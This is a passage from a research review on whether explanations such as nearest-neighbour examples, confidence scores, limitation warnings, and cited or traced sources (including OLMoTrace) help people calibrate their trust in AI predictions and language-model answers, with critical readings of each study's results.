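How the researchers measured similarity may matter more. Chen and colleagues compared the facts about each person or the words in each biography. Casolin and colleagues compared photographs using the final image-processing layer of the network that made the predictions. If that network confuses one species with another, it probably places the new photograph close to training photographs of the wrong species. These neighbours then tend to support the wrong prediction, whereas neighbours chosen using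 the original facts or words can contradict it. A study could test this directly by showing people neighbours from each source, both with and without labels.

Thinking aloud could also have contributed, because it makes people slow down and study an explanation they might otherwise skip. It can't have been enough on its own, since Chen and colleagues' participants also thought aloud when they saw feature weights, and the weights didn't significantly improve their accuracy. It may still have been necessary, because comparing two profiles line by line takes effort that a crowd worker earning $1.20 plus five cents per right answer may not make.

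The tasks also differed, but people and the model were about equally accurate in both experiments. Participants working alone were right about 60% of the time, and the model was right on about 60% of the chosen cases. One task used photographs and the other used text, but this is unlikely to explain the results by itself, because neighbours have helped people with some kinds of photograph.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), a much larger experiment, shows what can happen when a display hides the model's errors. In it, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. Each person made 32 decisions, answering before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some people also saw explanations, which included feature weights and nearest neighbours, while a control group saw none.

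According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin's experiment gave no evidence that neighbours improved decisions more than feature weights did. They note that it used only neighbours the model had classified correctly, and always showed one from the predicted class and one from another. Users therefore saw two correct classifications with every prediction, even where the model was often wrong. Chen and colleagues also suspect that this rule made the examples less similar to the case being predicted. A designer who hides the model's mistakes removes the evidence that seems to have helped users most in the smaller experiment.

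In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) reran Chen and colleagues' tasks with 14 AI models instead of people. On the income task, people had done best when shown neighbours, next best alone and worst when shown feature weights. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with this one, but only four matched it exactly. With three conditions, a random ranking would correlate positively half the time and match exactly one time in six.

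The 14 AI models don't count as independent tests because they were trained on similar data, which may have included the original paper. The biography task was less informative because the models did so well without help. The rerun therefore adds little evidence on whether neighbours would help people outside a think-aloud study.

### Photographs that people can check by eye

Neighbours that look different from the case can also expose a wrong prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers everyday objects and animals, and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from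 the predicted class.

In one trial, the classifier labelled a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, as a lorikeet. The three neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so a user could reject the label without knowing what a bee-eater was. Users can do this only when the difference is visible, but the display doesn't need to show them the classifier's mistakes.

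On ImageNet, participants were right 76.1% of the time with neighbours and 72.4% with the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues don't report this difference as significant, though they do report significant differences between neighbours and two kinds of heat map. On dog breeds, neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% with the confidence score alone to 57.2%, a statistically significant fall.

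Before each question, every participant saw three random training photographs of the predicted class, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of adding similar photographs to typical ones. A comparison with no photographs at all might have shown a larger effect.

The results for dogs come from an unusual mix of photographs. A third were ordinary photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, a third were ordinary ones it had labelled wrongly, and a third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had changed the pixels slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have been right 67% of the time, better than the average participant with any of the dog displays. A display that makes people accept more labels will therefore look harmful in these results, even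 though it would look helpful wherever the classifier is usually right.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated people's accuracy on ordinary dog photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. People shown neighbours did best at 82.9%, ahead of an automatic rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence level (81.1%). People who saw only the confidence score did worse than the rule. On adversarial dog photographs, however, both neighbours and heat maps tended to make people agree with wrong labels. The neighbours often belonged to a breed that looked almost identical to the real one, such as a mountain dog when the photograph showed a Gordon setter.

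On ImageNet, showing people the most similar training images made them about four percentage points more accurate at accepting or rejecting the model's label. The gain was about the same for ordinary photographs, where the label was usually right, and adversarial ones, where it was always wrong. A display that only made people more accepting or more sceptical would not have helped on both. This is some of the best evidence that training examples can help people judge case by case when to trust a prediction, but it only covers objects that most people recognise.

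Familiarity would also explain some of the bird results, because Casolin and colleagues' participants were not expected to know the species. Yang and colleagues' leaf experiment is a partial exception, perhaps because its displays included rival species for comparison.

In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of explanation in a simulated mushroom-picking task with 501 participants. Showing nearest neighbours generally improved decisions most, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed to help most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one. According to Casolin and colleagues, the examples in this experiment helped people only to identify wrong advice. If so, this is the opposite of what they found with birds, where examples made people worse at resisting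 errors.

An average over many cases can therefore hide two opposite effects. Before relying on neighbours, a designer would need to know how often wrong predictions come with neighbours that look convincingly similar.

### Adding a case with the opposite outcome

If similar cases from the predicted class can mislead, an obvious remedy is to also show the most similar case with a different outcome. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested this in *Cases are King* with a system that predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system used five facts about each person, including how much they had drunk and whether they had eaten. It explained each prediction by showing the most similar past case. In some trials, participants also saw the most similar case with the opposite outcome.

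The 89 participants in the analysis trusted the system about a quarter of a point less on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.02 to 0.51) when they saw the contrasting case as well as the most similar one. They also found the explanation less convincing. Gates and colleagues had expected the extra case to improve the explanation, and they describe its effect as detrimental.

By lowering trust, the display may have improved calibration. The researchers chose the 12 cases so that the system would be wrong on about half of them, yet average trust ratings were above the middle of the scale. The experiment can't show whether the display helped participants identify the errors, because they rated their trust but did not decide whether to accept each prediction.

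Gates and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh (2006), which found that contrasting cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought a recommendation was incorrect. This suggests that contrasting cases help mainly after a user has become suspicious. If so, showing them on request would do little for users who have no suspicions.

Training examples can also change how people think about a model's errors without changing how often they follow it. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, by Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), reports studies of explanations and error rates with 184 people. According to Gates and colleagues' summary, the explanations mainly affected people's understanding of why the classifier gets cases wrong.

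### Are confidence scores or warnings about limitations better?

Training examples take time to read, so they need to work better than simpler options, such as showing how likely the prediction is to be right or telling people about the model's weaknesses before they start.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. Showing a model's confidence helped calibrate people's trust but wasn't enough to improve the decisions they made with the model. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on trust calibration.

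Nizri and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of displayed probabilities matters. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve loans. Some saw a neural network's original probabilities and others saw calibrated ones.

Calibration reduced the average gap between the stated and actual frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people's trust ratings did not differ significantly, and their decisions followed the calibrated probabilities about as closely as the original ones. The original probabilities may already have been good enough that people could not notice the improvement over 20 cases.

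People's decisions followed the model more closely when Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. If people treat a stated 90% chance as though it were 80%, for example, the method displays a true 80% chance as 90%. This can help people act as though they had understood the true probability, but the displayed numbers are deliberately wrong, and anyone who takes them literally will be overconfident. The study mainly measured how closely people's decisions matched the model's probabilities, and that match can improve without people getting any better at spotting the model's errors.

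In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about a model's limitations. In this preregistered experiment, 418 people in the UK assessed an AI system's predictions of whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. With every prediction, they saw a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the result.

Before participants started, one group got basic information with no example predictions. Other groups saw two predictions that the system was confident about, two that it was unsure about, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the system's output. These were examples of the system's predictions, not the training examples behind the prediction on the screen.

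Seeing confident or unsure examples made little difference to people's trust or how well it matched the system's performance. On some measures of calibration, but not others, the group told about the system's limitations differed from the group given basic information. Ventura and colleagues conclude that only disclosing limitations had a reliable effect. But the group told about limitations had also seen two example predictions, and it did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the warning's effect.

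Ventura and colleagues also found that the particular set of 15 cases accounted, on average, for about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from measures of the system's performance. The introduction added only about 3%. They suggest that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

Some of that 31% probably arises simply because the system's accuracy differs between sets of cases. Someone who always reports 70% trust will be 20 points off if the system gets 90% of their cases right, but exactly right if it gets 70%. The set of cases accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in people's actual trust ratings.

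These results don't show whether examples are better or worse than simpler displays, because the experiments measured different things. Ventura and colleagues tested overall calibration by comparing each person's average ratings over 15 cases with overall measures of performance. A general warning may well improve overall calibration, but to help with individual cases, a warning has to identify the cases users should worry about, as the one about blurred photographs could.

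A single number could also convey some of the information that neighbours provide. The reliability score in the skin-lesion experiment already used nearest neighbours, by checking how consistently the network treated a photograph and similar training photographs. An interface could also warn users that the model was wrong on both of the most similar past cases, without displaying them. In Chen and colleagues' income task, someone who rejected predictions only when this happened would have been right in 78 of 104 trials, or 75%. Participants who read the full examples were right in 74. The rule was chosen with hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the warning may matter more than the details of the cases.

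### Would influential examples give the same warning?

Chen and colleagues mentioned influence functions as a more sophisticated way to choose examples, but used nearest neighbours because they were simpler. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used influence to choose water pipes as examples, but they reported trust ratings, not whether people followed right predictions and rejected wrong ones.

Changing the selection method could weaken the most useful signal in Chen and colleagues' display, because influence scores tend to be higher for training examples that the model fits badly. In logistic regression, an example's effect on the parameters is proportional to the gap between its true label, 0 or 1, and the predicted probability. If the true label is 1, the gap is 0.05 when the model gives that label a 95% probability and 0.95 when it gives it only 5% and misclassifies the example. With the same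 features, the misclassified example has 19 times as much influence.

The most influential examples may include many of the model's mistakes even when the current prediction is right. A user who had learned to reject a prediction after seeing two errors would then reject too many good ones. Two errors among influential examples may only reflect how the method ranks the training data, whereas two among nearest neighbours suggest that the model does badly on similar cases.

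Influential examples could still reveal problems that neighbours miss. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, they included the four children, whereas the nearest neighbours might have been adults with similar diagnoses. An experiment could test which display helps users more by showing the same predictions with either neighbours or influential examples. Both displays would give each example's true label and the model's prediction for it, and another group would see only the prediction being judged. The experiment would also need enough wrong predictions to measure RSR reliably, and a separate estimate of accuracy at the error rate users would meet in practice.

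## Does showing the sources of a language model's answer calibrate trust?

Showing sources beside a language model's answer can help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but only if the sources contradict the wrong answers and people notice. In the clearest test so far, links to web pages raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. In other experiments, links raised trust even when they were unrelated to the answer.

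All of this evidence comes from web pages, articles and calculations. No known experiment has shown people documents from a language model's training data and measured whether they follow its answers.

### Influence, support and retrieval

Suppose a language model writes, "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair." An interface could show the training documents with the highest influence scores for this sentence. If the scores are accurate, the model would have been less likely to write the sentence without those documents. They help explain the answer, but they may not be evidence that it is true. Some might be about other towers or fairs and never mention the Space Needle. Influence estimates are also still unreliable for models trained on billions of documents.

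The interface could instead show training documents that contain the same words or state the same fact. A museum's page about the tower would be good evidence that the sentence is true but weak evidence that the page caused the model to write it. Many other pages give the same date, so the model would probably have written the same thing without this one.

A system can also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching for documents when it answers and adding them to the model's input. A retrieved page may well have shaped the answer, but the answer could also have come from the model's training alone. The reader can use the page to check the date, but not to find out what the model learned in training.

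Research on tracing facts sometimes fails to distinguish influence from support. Park and colleagues define the task as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, but the benchmark they used tests support, because it scores a method on whether it finds training texts that express the fact.

### Matching an answer word for word

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches a model's entire training data for the words of its answer. They built it at the Allen Institute for AI for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

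1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance. The tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores. From a 450-token answer it keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
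4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by keyword similarity to the question and answer together, and colour them by relevance.

For the first step, the tool searches an index, because reading through the training data would be far too slow. The index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons. For each token in the answer, the tool looks up the text from that token to the end of the answer. The training data rarely contains that whole passage, but the entries on either side of where it would belong include the longest match, so one lookup per token is enough. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer on average.

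A text can share an answer's words without making the same claim. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used a fact-checking article about the false claim that windmills never produce as much energy as it takes to build them. The article repeats much of the claim in order to deny it. Word matching can also miss a true source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace could no longer trace longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables, because every new name broke the match.

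Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence supporting it. They suggest using the tool for fact-checking, but the user has to open the document, read the context and judge the website it came from. Their evaluation measured the documents' relevance, not users' trust or reliance. An AI judge gave the top document an average score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

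### Ranking documents by support

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to find the documents that support a language model's answer, even when the answer and the documents are worded differently. To know the right source in advance, they had AI models write 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that don't exist. They trained nine language models further on these articles and asked the models questions about the articles.

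They also wrote reworded versions of each article with the same facts. In addition, they wrote decoys that kept the topic and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answers. An attribution method passed on an answer if its ten highest-ranked documents included the original article or a reworded version.

Their best method was a small neural network trained on answers paired with their sources. It turns each answer and document into a list of numbers and learns to make the lists similar for true pairs and different for decoys. The table shows how often the top ten documents included a true source, averaged over the nine language models.

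| How the researchers asked the question | Best text-search method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Within a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| With words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Even for plain questions, nearly a quarter of the lists contained no true source, and a user would have to read all ten documents to find that out. The search was also far easier than a real one because it covered thousands of candidates instead of billions.

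A high score in this test doesn't establish that a source caused the answer. The test counts any version with the right facts as a source, whichever version the model learned from. The decoys also seem to have been part of the models' training text. If a model repeated an altered fact from a decoy, the test would still count the original article as the source. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

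### Experiments that measured decisions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help people judge an answer. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people's final answer agreed with the AI.

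| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Links without an explanation increased agreement when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. The effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = .002), although Kim and colleagues don't report the increase for right answers as significant on its own. They compared only final answers, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

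The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. When half the AI's answers were wrong, people who saw only links were right 52.6% of the time, compared with 51.5% for people who also saw an explanation. They would have been right 50% of the time by agreeing with every answer, so the links helped little. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, links with an explanation would do better than links alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

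People clicked a link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people clicked more often.

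The links were also unusually good. ChatGPT wrote the answers, but the links came from Perplexity, a separate AI search engine. Kim and colleagues found that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the answer beside them was wrong, so participants could use them to catch mistakes. The experiment tested whether sources help people judge if an answer is true. It did not test sources that explain how the AI reached its answer.

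Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting it in the same window. In their experiment, 208 people each saw eight claims, with a language model's verdict on whether each one was true. The model had based each verdict on two documents, which participants could open with a click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

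People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they could tell many of the wrong verdicts from the right ones. These rates did not differ significantly between the groups. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. The certainty score probably helped too, since people used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones.

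Most people (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking, since 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

People who said they had used the evidence more often reported lower trust in the system (r = −0.29), while those who said they had used the explanations more often reported higher trust (r = 0.26). These correlations don't show that reading evidence lowers trust, because distrust could equally have led people to read it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

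The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, including its 0.425 correlation between trust and reliance. That figure needs some caution because Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups hardly differed in trust or reliance, so these negative correlations are hard to reconcile with a positive one overall. The negative signs may be a mistake, since the paper's text describes people with higher trust as following the system more.

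Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit drafts written by a language model. One interface let them click on a sentence to see the passage it came from. The other split the model's answers into separate claims, matched each to evidence in the papers, and pointed out unsupported claims and omissions.

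Average trust was lower with the detailed display, at 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22 (p = .015). But participants kept about as much of the draft with either display, with similarity scores of 0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means no edits. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people relied on the text to avoid a tiring task. The similarity score measures how much participants edited, not whether their edits fixed errors, so it can't be used to tell whether either display improved calibration.

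### Experiments that measured ratings

Trust ratings can rise simply because an answer has citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, and others got citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

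Citations raised people's trust in answers even when the citations were random, though random ones raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which counted as checking it, for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a sample representative of the US population, also found that links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or made up. A random link contains no information about whether an answer is right, so the trust it adds can't be calibration.

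*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested whether information about sources helps people recognise the better of two answers. Twenty-one crowd workers compared pairs of answers to 30 questions, first without explanations and then with them. The explanations listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a source, or described how much of the topic the answer covered. People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

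That is a large change, but the explanations came close to identifying the worse answer. For example, some of the weaker answers came with a note that the response "has no traceable origin". Even so, in 45% of comparisons, people did not favour the better answer. Their comments show that some preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because six people made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

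Łajewska and Balog conclude that listing sources had the strongest effect on trust, mainly for factual questions. Their counts don't clearly support this. Linking individual statements to sources moved people from the worse answer to the better one in 27 cases, compared with 23 for a list of supporting passages and 19 for information about coverage. They base the contrast between factual and subjective questions on written comments, such as "Sources are not needed for subjective questions", and didn't test it directly.

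Law, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, found the sharpest separation between right and wrong claims. The citations in their study link to calculations instead of documents. If a chatbot says that 31.3% of shoppers abandoned their carts, the user can point at the number and see which visits the system counted and how it did the subtraction.

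In each of two experiments, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten such claims, shown with citations, program code or no explanation, on a scale from −3 to +3. In the first experiment, all the claims were correct. The average rating was 2.55 with citations and 0.93 without explanation. In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong.

| Second experiment | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
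|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 |

However, the display with citations marked the wrong claims in red and highlighted the inconsistency in the calculation, so participants could get the right answer by trusting the colour. The markings were always correct because the researchers had planted the errors, whereas an automatic checker's markings would sometimes be wrong. Neither experiment tested whether people can use unmarked citations to find errors. Law and colleagues also point out that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether people made better decisions.

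### Would training documents work as well?

The experiments with retrieved sources can partly make up for the lack of research on training documents, because a training document shown beside an answer looks to a user much like any other web page. People would probably open it more often if it were in the same window as the answer, read less of it if they also had an explanation, and trust the answer more simply because the document was there.

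These experiments can't show whether training documents would help people catch errors, because that depends on how the interface chooses the documents. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A web search for the question would find pages that name Canberra. A search of the training data for the model's exact words would find pages that contain the false sentence, and the most influential documents might include the ones that led the model to make the mistake. Showing either kind of training document could make the error look well supported, much as the neighbouring bird photographs did when the network that chose them had also misidentified the bird.

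A user might still notice that the matching page is a joke or an old forum post. This would be a useful warning, but it requires judging the source's quality. Warren and colleagues removed the names of their sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was from its language and format. Some took statistics as a good sign.

Showing training documents may also mislead people about what caused an answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many took its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. One said that a citation implies the information came from that source. People would have even more reason to think so if an interface showed that the model had trained on the document.

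Researchers could test all this now, because OLMoTrace is public and returns results within seconds. But they would need a model whose complete training data they can search, and developers often keep that data private.
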